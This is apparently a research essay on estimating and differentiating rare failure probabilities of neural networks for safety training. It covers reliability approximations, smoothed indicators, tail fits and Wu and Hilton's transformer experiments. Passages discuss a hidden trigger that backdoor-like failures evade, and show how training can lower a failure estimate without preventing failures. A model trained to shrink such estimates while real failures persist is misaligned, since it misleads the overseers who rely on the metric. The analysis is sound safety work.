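P ≈ Φ(−β)

The gradient of β is −∇θg / ‖∇ₓg‖ at x\*, because raising the margin moves the boundary towards the mean. This gives

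∇P ≈ φ(β) × ∇θg(x\*; θ) / ‖∇ₓg(x\*; θ)‖

Finding x\* means minimising the distance from the mean subject to the constraint g ≥ 0. One backward pass through the model then gives both gradients in the formula. In the running example, x\* = 4, and the approximation is exact for both P and dP/db.

Curvature makes the approximation less accurate. Suppose failure occurs when x₁ ≥ b + x₂²/2, with b = 4, so the boundary bends away from the mean. The nearest failure point is still at distance 4, but the approximation overestimates both P and the size of dP/db by a factor of about 2.3. The two errors mostly cancel in the log-gradient, where the true value is −4.31 and the approximation gives −4.23.

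Curvature can cause much larger errors when there are many inputs. Suppose a model with 100 standard normal inputs fails whenever the input is more than 14 away from the mean. The true failure probability is 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, but the approximation gives Φ(−14) = 7.8 × 10⁻⁴⁵ because it counts only the inputs beyond one flat surface, while the real failure region surrounds the mean. The estimated log-gradient with respect to the radius is off by only a factor of two, at −14.1 instead of −7.1, but a trainer who relied on the estimated P would conclude that the model was already safe.

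A second failure region can change the gradient even when its effect on P is modest. In an example from Dubourg and colleagues, failure occurs when x₂ ≥ 5 − (x₁ − e)²/2, with e = 0.1. The boundary is a parabola whose left and right sides come within 2.91 and 3.09 of the mean. Increasing e moves the left side closer and the right side farther away.

| Method | P | Derivative of log P with respect to e |
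|---|---|---|
| Nearest failure only | 1.83 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 |
| Sum over both nearby failures | 2.82 × 10⁻³ | 0.85 |
| Exact | 3.02 × 10⁻³ | 0.83 |

Using only the nearest failure leaves out the region that recedes, so the derivative is 3.6 times too large. Applying the approximation to each region separately and adding the results removes most of the error, but the search must find every region that matters. Dubourg and colleagues warn that the error from replacing a model with such an approximation is often difficult or impossible to quantify. Comparing Φ(−β) with an importance-sampling estimate of P, using a proposal centred at x\*, provides a partial check, but this can also miss a distant region.

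### Is this just adversarial training?

Wu and Hilton argue that lowering an importance-sampling estimate by gradient descent means finding failing inputs and training on them, which "is essentially the well-known method of adversarial training". Taken literally, this can't be right for parameters that move the failure boundary, because the importance-sampling estimate has zero derivative with respect to them. It is more useful to compare adversarial training with the exact gradient of P.

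Adversarial training applies a loss ℓ(g) to each failure it finds, so its gradient is the average of ℓ′(g) × ∇θg over those failures. The exact gradient is also a weighted average of ∇θg. Both methods therefore lower the margin on particular inputs, but they differ in which inputs they use and how they weight them.

The two directions agree when there is one failure region and ∇θg is similar throughout it. Adversarial training uses inputs beyond the boundary instead of the inputs on it that the exact gradient uses, but rare failures often lie just past the boundary. In the running example, the average failure exceeds the threshold by only 0.23. Both methods raise b, though the size of the step depends on the loss.

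The weights matter more when there are several failure regions. Suppose a model fails when x₁ ≥ b₁ or x₂ ≥ b₂, where b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 5. The exact gradient is 90 times larger for b₁ than for b₂. If an attack finds both kinds of failure equally often, adversarial training with a constant ℓ′ raises both thresholds at the same rate. If it finds only the second kind, eliminating those failures would reduce P by only 0.9%. Equal weights may be better if the developer expects an attacker to look for the rarer failure. Training with them resembles minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the two probabilities, rather than P or log P.

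Importance weights bring the methods closer but don't make them equivalent. Wu and Hilton note that any method for finding failures can become an importance-sampling method if the importance weights can be computed. If we apply these weights to the failures and use the margin as the loss, adversarial training follows the gradient of E[max(0, g)], the average amount by which the margin exceeds zero. In the running example, the derivative of E[max(0, g)] with respect to b is −P, or −3.17 × 10⁻⁵, while the derivative of P is −1.34 × 10⁻⁴. Reducing the average excess usually reduces P, but the average excess gives more weight to severe failures.

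This difference can favour adversarial training. Suppose a hidden trigger appears in one input in a million and raises the average margin from −10 to 10, while the rest of the input varies the margin with a standard deviation of 1. P is then 10⁻⁶, but almost no inputs lie near the boundary, so the density of the margin at zero is below 10⁻²². The exact gradient is practically zero because no small parameter change would fix these failures. Training on examples with the trigger can still lower their margins step by step until they stop failing.

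Wu and Hilton's claim is most convincing as a statement about search. They note that importance sampling is at least as hard as the search problem in adversarial training, because both must find failing inputs. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Rays and nearest-failure searches would not work here either, because they also need to find a failing input.

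### Large networks and text inputs

The evidence for these estimators comes mostly from problems much simpler than a large neural network, so it doesn't establish how accurate they would be on one. Van Ackooij and Henrion assume a convex margin, Xian and colleagues assume a linear system, and Peng and colleagues test their method on loan repayment, quality control charts and financial options.

Finding the boundary points will probably take most of the computation, since a single backward pass at each point then gives the gradients with respect to the input and all the parameters. With 100 inputs and the flat boundary from the earlier table, getting dP/db to within 10% takes about 600,000 random rays. If each ray needs ten forward passes to locate a crossing, one gradient takes six million passes, more than the 3.2 million plain draws needed to estimate P to the same accuracy. A good fixed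 direction would require far fewer passes, but a deep network may have many failure regions in different directions. The search could also miss a narrow failure region between two points it evaluates.

The ray formula also assumes normally distributed inputs, which real images are not. If a generative model produces the images from normal random numbers, we can search over those numbers and treat the generator and the classifier as one function. The gradient is then for failures on generated images, which may differ from real ones.

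Text poses a more basic problem under argmax decoding because the exact gradient is zero wherever it exists, however many samples we draw. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so P is the sum of the probabilities of the prompts that fail. As the parameters change, this sum stays constant until some prompt starts or stops failing, and then it jumps. This applies to Wu and Hilton's experiments. There are so many possible prompts that the jumps may be small enough for P to follow a smooth trend over larger parameter changes, but estimating that trend requires an approximation. A trainer can instead sample the model's outputs at positive temperature and use the score-function gradient, but this minimises a different failure probability.

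## Replacing the failure indicator with a smooth function

Replacing the jump in the failure indicator with a gradual rise also provides a gradient. Each input then contributes an amount that varies continuously with its margin, so automatic differentiation gives a nonzero gradient, even for text prompts under argmax decoding. However, training then lowers a smoothed version of P, which can differ from P by a large factor when failures are rare.

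### Two smoothed indicators

The two usual choices are the sigmoid and the Gaussian smoothed indicator:

- Sigmoid: 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ))
- Gaussian: Φ(g/τ)

The sigmoid and the Gaussian version both equal 1/2 at the failure boundary and approach the true indicator as the bandwidth τ, which has the same units as the margin, goes to zero. The Gaussian version is also the probability of failure after adding normal noise with standard deviation τ to the margin, so its average is the exact failure probability of a slightly noisier model. The sigmoid corresponds to logistic noise, which has heavier tails and a standard deviation of about 1.8τ.

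Write P_τ for the smoothed probability and k for the bell-shaped slope of the smoothed indicator, which is φ in the Gaussian case. By the chain rule,

∇P_τ(θ) = E[(1/τ) × k(g/τ) × ∇θg]

This is a weighted average of ∇θg in which only inputs within a few bandwidths of the boundary have much weight. The weights (1/τ) × k(g/τ) integrate to one over g, so as τ shrinks the average approaches the boundary gradient, f(0) × E[∇θg | g = 0]. The average uses near misses and slight failures in place of inputs exactly on the boundary. Statisticians call this a kernel estimate, and Au and Cao (2025) use one in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* to estimate the boundary gradient for engineering structures.

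### The bias in the running example

Adding normal noise with standard deviation τ to x gives a normal variable with variance 1 + τ², so the smoothed probability has an exact formula:

P_τ = Φ(−b / √(1 + τ²))

At b = 4 this gives:

| Bandwidth τ | P_τ / P | Smoothed dP/db relative to the true value | Smoothed log-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −4.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.08 | −4.19 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.33 | −4.07 |
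| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | −3.42 |
| 1 | 74 | 39 | −2.21 |

Near the threshold, the normal density falls by a factor of e over a distance of about 1/b, or 0.25 here, so a bandwidth of 0.5 is large even though it is only half the standard deviation. Compared with the density at 4, the density is 6.5 times as large at 3.5 and only 0.12 times as large at 4.5. The kernel gives inputs at 3.5 and 4.5 equal weight, so inputs just below the threshold dominate the average.

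For small τ, the relative bias of dP/db is about (b² − 1)τ²/2. Keeping this bias constant requires shrinking τ roughly in proportion to 1/b, so rarer failures need narrower smoothing. At b = 6, a bandwidth of 0.1 makes P 20% too high instead of 9%, and a bandwidth of 0.5 makes it 41 times its true value.

Smoothing distorts the log-gradient much less. At τ = 0.5 the log-gradient is only 19% too small, because smoothing inflates the gradient and the probability by similar factors, which mostly cancel in their ratio. Its relative error in this example is about τ² for small τ, however rare the failures are. This cancellation requires smoothing the gradient and the probability with the same bandwidth.

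It also depends on having a single failure region. In the earlier example with separate thresholds at 4 and 5, the exact gradient is 90 times larger for the first threshold than for the second. Smoothing reduces this ratio to 37 at τ = 0.5 and to 9.5 at τ = 1. Wide smoothing therefore gives the rarer failure more weight than it has in P, which changes the direction of the update as well as its size.

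The sigmoid needs even narrower bandwidths. It overestimates P by 32% with τ = 0.1 and by a factor of 73 with τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.5 it also gives a log-gradient of −1.90, less than half the true size. On the safe side, the sigmoid's weight falls off as exp(−|g|/τ), while the density of inputs rises roughly as exp(b|g|). Once τ exceeds 1/b, the density rises faster than the weight falls. At τ = 0.5, most of the average comes from inputs around x = 2, which are far from failing.

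The scale of the margin also affects P_τ. Multiplying every logit of a classifier by five changes none of its decisions, but it has the same effect on P_τ as dividing τ by five. In the running example with τ = 0.5, this would lower the smoothed probability from 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ without changing P. Gradient descent can therefore reduce P_τ just by enlarging the logits. The exact boundary gradient doesn't push the logits in this direction, because rescaling them doesn't move the boundary where the margin is zero. Dividing the margin by its standard deviation over ordinary inputs, and differentiating through that division, prevents the problem.

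### Trading bias against noise

A narrower bandwidth reduces the bias but leaves fewer draws near the boundary. To find the best compromise for a single parameter, let m(u) be the density of the margin at u times the average of ∇θg among inputs with that margin. The true gradient is m(0). For a Gaussian kernel, the average of the estimate is

∫ φ(z) × m(τz) dz ≈ m(0) + τ² × m″(0)/2

The term proportional to τ drops out because the kernel is symmetric. The squared bias therefore grows as τ⁴. The variance over N draws is approximately

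0.28 × f(0) × E[(∇θg)² | g = 0] / (Nτ)

because about Nτ × f(0) draws land within the band, and 0.28 is the integral of φ². Writing A and B for the constants, the mean squared error is

Aτ⁴ + B/(Nτ), which is lowest at τ = (B / (4AN))^(1/5)

*Stochastic Programming with Probability* (2007) gives the same rates for problems with a probability constraint: a bias of order τ² and a variance of order 1/τ for the gradient. Smoothing doesn't increase the order of the variance of the probability estimate, so a bandwidth that gives a precise estimate of P can still give a noisy gradient.

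At the best bandwidth, the typical error falls as N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−1/2) for an unbiased estimate. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 316 times as many draws instead of 100. The running example shows what this means for dP/db:

| | Plain sampling | Proposal N(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Draws needed for a 10% error | 3.5 million | 1,150 |
| Best bandwidth at that error | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Error with a million draws | 17% | 0.7% |
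| Best bandwidth with a million draws | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Importance sampling does not change the smoothing bias at a given bandwidth, but it cuts the variance by a factor of about 3,000, which allows a bandwidth five times narrower with the same number of draws. A 1% error still takes about 360,000 draws from N(4, 1), compared with 42,000 for the unbiased gradient with respect to μ.

The proposal also has to produce near misses. A proposal that generates only failures is fine for estimating P, but it would omit the gradient contributions from the safe side of the boundary. With a narrow bandwidth, the estimated gradient would be about half its true size.

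Au and Cao combined kernel smoothing with subset simulation, so that one simulation gives both the failure probability and its derivative. They set the bandwidth with Scott's rule, σ × (4/(3N))^(1/5), where σ is the standard deviation of the output and N is the number of samples in the current level. They used three levels of 1,000 samples each, reaching probabilities of about 10⁻³, and repeated each test 1,000 times. When they divided the derivative by the failure probability, a bias appeared at probabilities below about 10⁻² and grew as the probability decreased.

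One of their outputs was normal with standard deviation 1, as in the running example. For that output, we calculate that Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.27, which makes the derivative 33% too large at P = 10⁻³ and 64% too large at b = 4. Scott's rule is optimal for estimating the density of normal data as a whole, but it smooths too much in the tail, where the density changes over much shorter distances. Au and Cao also estimated P without smoothing, so the bias didn't cancel in the ratio.

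In their other tests, the gradient estimates were noisier for some parameters than for others. In a five-storey building that could buckle, the stiffness of the second storey mattered only when that storey was the weakest, so its gradient was zero in about 80% of samples and the estimate was noisy. In an oscillator with 400 random inputs, the estimates for the natural frequency varied about ten times as much as those for the damping. A neural network's gradient estimates could also be noisy for parameters that affect only some of its failures.

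### Gradients that look precise because they miss the boundary

The usual safeguard against noise is to compute a standard error from the batch, but this can fail badly when the bandwidth is very narrow. Suppose a trainer draws batches of 100 from N(4, 1) with τ = 0.001. About 73% of the batches contain no draw within four bandwidths of the boundary, so nearly every contribution is close to zero and both the estimated gradient and its standard error are tiny. In the other batches, a single draw on the boundary makes the estimate about ten times too large.

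*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) calls this empirical bias. Its simplest example is a variable that equals 1/β with a small probability β and zero otherwise. The variable has mean 1 and variance 1/β − 1, but a small sample usually contains only zeros. The paper studies this bias in differentiable simulators, which are physics programs that can compute how an outcome changes with a robot's actions. Collisions and friction create jumps in the outcome, and many simulators replace a jump with a steep slope. A random trajectory hits a slope of width ν with probability proportional to ν. As ν shrinks, the true variance of the gradient grows as 1/ν, but the variance measured in a small sample goes to zero.

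Suh and colleagues added normal noise to the controls and compared gradients obtained by differentiating the simulator with score-function gradients. They also tested a mixture of the two. The results depended on the task:

- When throwing a ball over a wall, the simulator gradient got stuck where the outcome was flat, while the other two methods found the best throw.
- When pushing one block with another through a spring, the simulator gradient did better with a soft spring and the score-function gradient with a spring 100 times stiffer.
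- In a friction task, the simulator gradient improved faster at first, but performance collapsed when the block slid off the one beneath it.
- In a tennis task with 21 control parameters, the simulator gradient led to a policy that still missed many balls, while the other two methods found one that worked.

The score-function gradient isn't available for a deterministic classifier with fixed inputs, so you can't switch to it when the smoothed gradient looks suspicious.

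The mixture weights the two gradients by their measured variances, but limits the weight on the simulator gradient when the two disagree by more than a set tolerance. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments and found that this tolerance needed separate tuning for each task, with values ranging from 0.005 to 10⁸. They proposed a simpler test, which trusts the simulator gradient only if

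v + e ≥ 2(1 − c) × V/s² − 2‖ḡ‖²

Here v is the measured variance of the gradients, e an allowance for sampling error, V the variance of the outcomes, s the standard deviation of the added noise and ḡ the average gradient. The constant c controls how far the outcome may depart from a locally quadratic function. If outcomes vary a lot, the gradients should vary too, so outcomes that jump between two values while every gradient is zero fail the test. Onoda and colleagues used c = 0.3 for all the tasks and found that results hardly changed for c between 0.1 and 0.9.

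This test would still miss the worst case for rare failures, which is a batch with no failures and no near misses. The outcomes in such a batch don't vary either, so both sides of the inequality are close to zero and the test passes. It can be useful only after a proposal has made both outcomes common.

Onoda and colleagues also found that empirical bias matters less in some realistic tasks. They simulated walking and balancing robots, made contacts 10 to 50 times stiffer than usual for two of them, and still got strong results by weighting the two gradients by their variances at each time step. Adding the older safeguard against empirical bias didn't help. Training against rare failures is probably more like the ball-and-wall task, because the indicator is flat for almost every input.

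### Choosing and shrinking the bandwidth

A trainer can avoid both excessive bias and empty bands with the following procedure:

1. Draw a pilot sample from a proposal that produces both failures and near misses, and compute the margins and importance weights.
2. Estimate the distance ℓ over which the density of the margin changes by a factor of e near zero. To do this, add up the weights in equal bands of width δ just below and just above the boundary, and divide δ by the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals.
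3. Start with τ around ℓ and reduce it to a third or a quarter of ℓ as training settles. When the density is roughly exponential and ∇θg varies little, the relative bias of the Gaussian version is about (τ/ℓ)²/2.
4. Compute the effective number of draws near the boundary, which is (Σ wk)² / Σ (wk)², where w is the importance weight and k is the kernel's value at that draw. About 100 effective draws give a 10% sampling error when ∇θg is similar among them.
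5. Recompute the gradient with half the bandwidth on the same draws. If it changes by more than the sampling error, reduce τ and draw more samples.
6. Measure ℓ again as P falls.

In the running example, bands of width 0.25 give ℓ = 0.25, as expected. At a gap of 6 the distance is about 1/6, so a bandwidth that was narrow enough early in training becomes too wide later. If the effective number of draws is low, more samples or a better proposal is a safer fix than widening the band, which may bring back a large bias. The effective number can be misleading if every draw is far from the boundary, so it helps to also count the draws within two or three bandwidths of it.

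Annealing, which starts with a wide bandwidth and gradually narrows it, lets early updates use inputs farther from the failure boundary. Suh and colleagues suggest a similar schedule, in which a simulator becomes less smooth and more realistic as training proceeds, but they didn't test it. Annealing doesn't help with every failure. In the earlier example of a hidden trigger, margins average −10 without the trigger and 10 with it. A bandwidth of 5 gives triggered inputs a usable slope, but it gives ordinary inputs the same slope, and they are a million times more common. The gradient would then mostly push inputs that already pass further from failure.

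Because the bias is proportional to τ² at small bandwidths, two estimates can be combined to cancel most of it:

D₀ ≈ (4 × D(τ/2) − D(τ)) / 3

Here D(τ) is the gradient estimated with bandwidth τ, and D₀ is the value extrapolated to τ = 0. With τ = 0.2 in the running example, D(τ) and D(τ/2) are 33% and 8% too large, and D₀ is 0.9% too small. If both estimates use the same draws, the variance of D₀ is about 27% higher than that of D(0.1).

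Extrapolation works only when the bandwidths are already small. With τ = 1 and 0.5, the formula gives about −7 times the true derivative, so gradient descent would move b in the wrong direction. A third bandwidth, half the second, provides a check. If the difference between successive estimates doesn't shrink about fourfold, the bandwidths are still too wide or the estimates too noisy.

### Smoothing that importance weights correct

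Many reliability methods use a smoothed indicator only to find failures. They sample inputs from a distribution proportional to p(x) × Φ(g/τ), or the sigmoid equivalent, and then estimate P with the true indicator. Weighting each failure in proportion to 1/Φ(g/τ) corrects for the smoothing, so the bandwidth τ affects the noise in the estimate but not the value it converges to. If we could sample this distribution exactly in the running example and knew its normalising constant, the squared relative error of the estimate would be 7.6 with τ = 0.5 and 0.3 with τ = 0.1.

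Sequential importance sampling starts with a bandwidth wide enough to estimate the smoothed probability from ordinary draws, then narrows it in stages, reweighting the samples each time. In the running example, the smoothed probability is 0.10 at τ = 3. Narrowing the bandwidth to 2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 and finally zero multiplies it by 0.36, 0.064, 0.074, 0.20 and 0.92 in turn, which gives P. Each factor is an average that a moderate number of samples can estimate. Eshra and colleagues note that such methods need neighbouring distributions to be close and well sampled, which takes a lot of computation.

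*Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* samples a single smoothed target instead of working in stages. It recommends a logistic curve with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.6, after rescaling the margin so that its value at the mean input falls in a standard range. It usually places the curve's midpoint slightly inside the failure region. A second round of importance sampling then estimates the normalising constant, and the final estimate of P is unbiased. Uribe and colleagues use smoothing to improve the cross-entropy method, because with a smooth indicator, samples that don't fail can also help fit the proposal.

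These corrections fix the estimate of P, but the estimate's derivative with respect to b is still zero. To get a gradient, a trainer can use a wide bandwidth to generate samples on both sides of the boundary and a narrower one to compute the gradient. Importance weights correct for the wide bandwidth, but the bias from the narrower one remains.

### Smoothing left in the objective

In optimisation under uncertainty, engineers often minimise the smoothed probability or use it in a chance constraint, which limits how likely a design is to fail. *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* (2019) replaces the indicator in such a constraint with a smooth function. It keeps the bandwidth positive to balance bias against variance, whereas earlier methods tried to shrink it to zero. Wide smoothing usually makes the constraint stricter than necessary, but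 the solutions vary less between samples and take less computation. In the running example, smoothing likewise overestimates P at every bandwidth. A constraint with τ = 0.5 would therefore require a larger gap than necessary, which is safe but reduces task performance.

*Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) searches for designs whose failure probability is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. It fits a statistical model to the system's output and replaces the main indicator with the model's predicted chance of failure. The objective still contains other indicators that make it discontinuous, which the method smooths. Because ordinary draws lie so far from failure that the gradient is nearly zero, the method draws inputs from a normal distribution with three times the original standard deviation.

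Widening the distribution in this way doesn't require knowing where failures lie, but in the running example it gives a squared relative error of about 41 for P, compared with 4.5 for N(4, 1). It also scales poorly, because each additional input unrelated to failure multiplies the average squared weight by about 2.2. With ten such inputs, the method would be less accurate than plain sampling.

Classifier training usually leaves out the indicator. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, measure how often a classifier errs when random noise corrupts its inputs. They consider this error rate unsuitable for training because of its gradients, so they instead minimise the cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability of the correct class) on noisy inputs. One random perturbation per training image was often enough.

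They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows test error rates. The noise is uniform, with a maximum of roughly 25 out of 255 brightness levels.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 42.4% |
| With the same noise | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial | 11.9% | 13.9% |

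Training with noise reduced the error on noisy images to about a quarter, but increased it on clean ones. It also did better than adversarial training, which took about six times as long. But against deliberately chosen perturbations of about 8 brightness levels, the noise-trained classifier was right only 3.0% of the time, compared with 40.1% for the adversarially trained one.

These failure rates are around 10%, so ordinary batches contained plenty of failures. The loss behaves differently when failures are rare. With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(g)), and its slope, which sets each input's weight in the gradient, is a sigmoid with a bandwidth of 1. Failures get the largest weights, but ordinary inputs keep a small weight too, so the gradient isn't concentrated on inputs near the boundary. In the running example, failures would contribute less than 0.1% of the average gradient,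 and inputs that are already safe would contribute the rest. Training would therefore lower P only to the extent that widening the safe inputs' margins also fixes the failures.

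## Differentiating a tail fitted to sampled outputs

Smoothing needs inputs near the failure boundary, and an ordinary batch rarely contains any. Tail extrapolation instead fits a curve to the margins of ordinary inputs and estimates the failure probability from the part of the curve beyond zero. The fitted curve changes smoothly with the margins, so automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of the estimate with respect to the model's parameters.

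### A normal fit to the margins

The simplest version assumes that the margin is normally distributed:

1. Draw N inputs from the original distribution and compute their margins gᵢ.
2. Compute the mean m and standard deviation s of the margins.
3. Estimate the failure probability as P̂ = Φ(m/s).
4. Backpropagate through Φ, s and m into the model.

A model that usually passes has a negative m, so −m/s is the number of standard deviations between the average input and failure. Writing zᵢ = (gᵢ − m)/s for the standardised margin, the chain rule gives

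∇P̂ = (φ(m/s) / s) × the average of (1 − (m/s) × zᵢ) × ∇θgᵢ

The method does well in the running example, where the margin x − b really is normal. The squared relative error of P̂ is about 161 divided by the number of draws, so a 10% error takes 16,000 ordinary draws, compared with 3.2 million for counting failures. The derivative with respect to b takes about 13,000. At a gap of 6, where P is about 10⁻⁹, the method needs 72,000 draws for P, while counting failures would need 100 billion. Multiplying every logit by five leaves m/s unchanged, so training can't lower this estimate just by enlarging the logits, although it can lower a smoothed indicator that way.

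These savings come from assuming that the margin stays normal out to failure, which ordinary draws can't confirm. In the earlier hidden-trigger example, where ordinary margins average −10, a batch without the trigger gives an estimate of Φ(−10), or about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, when the true probability is 10⁻⁶. Even a batch of 1,000 with one triggered input gives only about 10⁻¹⁷.

### Lowering the estimate without preventing failures

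When m/s = −4, the gradient formula gives each input a weight proportional to 1 + 4zᵢ. Training on this estimate by gradient descent would lower the margin of an input three standard deviations above the mean, which has a weight of 13. It would also raise the margin of an input three standard deviations below the mean, which has a weight of −11, and so move a very safe input towards failure. About 40% of inputs have negative weights. Raising their margins narrows the spread of the margins, which makes the fitted tail thinner.

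This can change the estimate greatly without changing P. Suppose training moves every margin below −4 in the running example halfway to −4 and leaves the others unchanged. The mean rises to −3.80 and the standard deviation falls to 0.765, so the estimate drops from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, although every input that failed before still fails.

Training might also reduce real failures, because it lowers the high margins at the same time. If the same features of the model produce both the ordinary variation and the failures, reducing the variation should reduce the failures too. A trainer can't use the same estimate to check whether this has happened, and needs a separate estimate of P, for instance from importance sampling.

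### Wu and Hilton's comparison of four estimators

Wu and Hilton tested how well such fits predict real failure rates, using three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers. They used eight input distributions, each producing prompts of 21 to 34 independently drawn tokens. The distributions included hexadecimal strings, Python code, English words, Spanish text and a prompt with a repeating pattern of letters and words. They developed their methods on four distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

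For each model and distribution, 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) were run to measure how often each token had the highest logit. The targets were 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, except for hexadecimal strings, where only 159 tokens qualified in the 2-layer model and 135 in the 4-layer model, and all of them were used. Measurements near 10⁻⁹ are rough because a token with that probability appears only about four times in 2³² prompts. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, which is too few for plain sampling.

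Two of the four methods use importance sampling:

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** makes some tokens more likely at each position. It computes how much each token would raise the target's logit, using gradients averaged over many prompts, and multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that score. It draws 256 batches and updates the scores after each one.
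- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** favours whole prompts that give the target a high logit. It takes a random walk through the prompts, changing one token at a time and using gradients to suggest replacements, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other two extrapolate from ordinary prompts. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is close to the normal fit above. It measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and returns

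exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c

where Wu and Hilton fitted a, b, c and ε to the known probabilities of the target tokens for each distribution.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the model's last activation vector, which a final matrix converts into logits:

1. Record this vector for n ordinary prompts, then shift and rescale the vectors so that they have mean zero and uncorrelated components of variance 1.
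2. Find the shortest rescaled vector that would make the model output the target token.
3. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
4. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives n² synthetic vectors, and return the fraction that produce the target.

With 2¹⁶ prompts, QLD has 2³² synthetic vectors, and sorting lets it count the successes without checking each one. If the part and the remainder contribute equally to the rare output, about 1/√P prompts are enough for a nonzero estimate, or about 32,000 for P = 10⁻⁹. If only one of them matters, recombining them doesn't help. The method also assumes the two are independent, and any dependence biases the estimate.

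Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so errors on the rarest tokens count as much as errors on the others. It penalises underestimates more heavily: an estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted the outputs of every method except GLD with the fitted curve axᶜ + b described earlier, and checked each token against a curve fitted to the other tokens.

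The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The baseline is the best single guess for all tokens, and plain sampling could do no better. The last column shows the typical factor by which an estimate was wrong, calculated from a second measure, the squared error of the log-probability.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error factor, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
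| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger two, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. QLD's advantage over the constant shrank from 0.80 to 0.46 as the models grew, and GLD was hardly better than the constant at any size. The ranking varied between distributions. For example, QLD beat MHIS on Spanish text with the 4-layer model, scoring 1.77 against 2.19 (lower is better).

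QLD also reuses the same 65,536 prompts for all 256 target tokens, while the importance-sampling methods need new samples for each one. The scores don't measure this advantage, but it would save a lot of computation when training to reduce many failure modes.

### Which of the four estimates have a usable gradient

Of the four methods, only GLD gives a gradient that a trainer could use without modification. Its output is a smooth function of μ and σ, which are both averages of differentiable quantities. A trainer would hold a, b, c and ε fixed. However, GLD is also the least accurate of the four, and its estimate can fall in the same misleading way as Φ(m/s).

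QLD returns a count divided by n², so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. ITGIS and MHIS average a weighted failure indicator, so their derivatives are also zero wherever they exist when the proposals are held fixed, as they should be.

QLD would need only a small change to become differentiable. For a given remainder, the values of the component along the chosen direction that produce the target form a single interval from ℓ to r. If we model this component as normal instead of using its sampled values, the probability that it lands in the interval is Φ(r) − Φ(ℓ), which is differentiable as long as the same competing tokens set the interval's limits. Wu (2025) tried a normal model for one of the two components in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. This version could return a nonzero estimate even when every synthetic vector was far from producing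 the target, but it was less accurate than the original QLD.

Wu and Hilton propose training on estimates like these but don't test the idea. They are interested in extrapolation despite its lower accuracy because it doesn't search for failing inputs, so it might reduce failures that adversarial training can't find. They call extrapolation a "non-constructive" class of methods in their conference slides.

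Wu's undergraduate thesis doesn't test the proposal either. It repeats the language-model experiment and again leaves the training for later. It does train networks with fewer than 100 parameters on differentiable estimates of their accuracy, but those estimates come from the networks' weights instead of a fit to sampled outputs. The failures were also common; in one case, training raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%.

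### Fitting a line to the largest scores

Since a normal fit to all the margins depends mostly on ordinary inputs, an obvious improvement is to fit only the largest ones. A method that Erik Jones and colleagues published in 2025 does this with a straight line. Given M inputs with risk scores, where a higher score is worse, it takes the ten largest and estimates that a fraction i/M of all inputs score at least as high as the i-th largest. It then fits a line to the logarithms of these fractions by least squares:

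log Pr[score > t] ≈ at + b₀

Extending the line to a failure threshold gives log P, and extending it to −log n gives the score that about one input in n exceeds. The method assumes that the tail falls off exponentially and that the M inputs are representative of it.

A normal tail falls faster than that. In the running example, suppose the ten largest of 1,000 draws lie exactly at the normal quantiles for their ranks. The line then has a slope of −3.0 and gives an estimate of P of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, about twice the true value. The slope is also the estimated derivative of log P with respect to the threshold. The true derivative is −4.23. At a threshold of 6, the estimate of P is 170 times the true value. Random variation in the ten draws would add further error.

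The safest inputs no longer affect the estimate, but training can still lower it by narrowing the spread of the ten largest values. Differentiating the line at a threshold of 4 shows that gradient descent would lower the top five values and raise the other five. This makes the line steeper, which lowers the extrapolated probability.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) trains models through this kind of fit. However, its loss measures the forecast's error, and a model can have a predictable tail without having a low failure probability.

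They split a pool of inputs into a small fit set of M inputs and a larger deployment set of N. The line comes from the ten largest scores in the fit set, with i/(M + 1) in place of i/M as the estimated fraction. For each of the highest scores in the deployment set, the line gives a forecast Q̂ⱼ, which the loss compares with the actual score Yⱼ:

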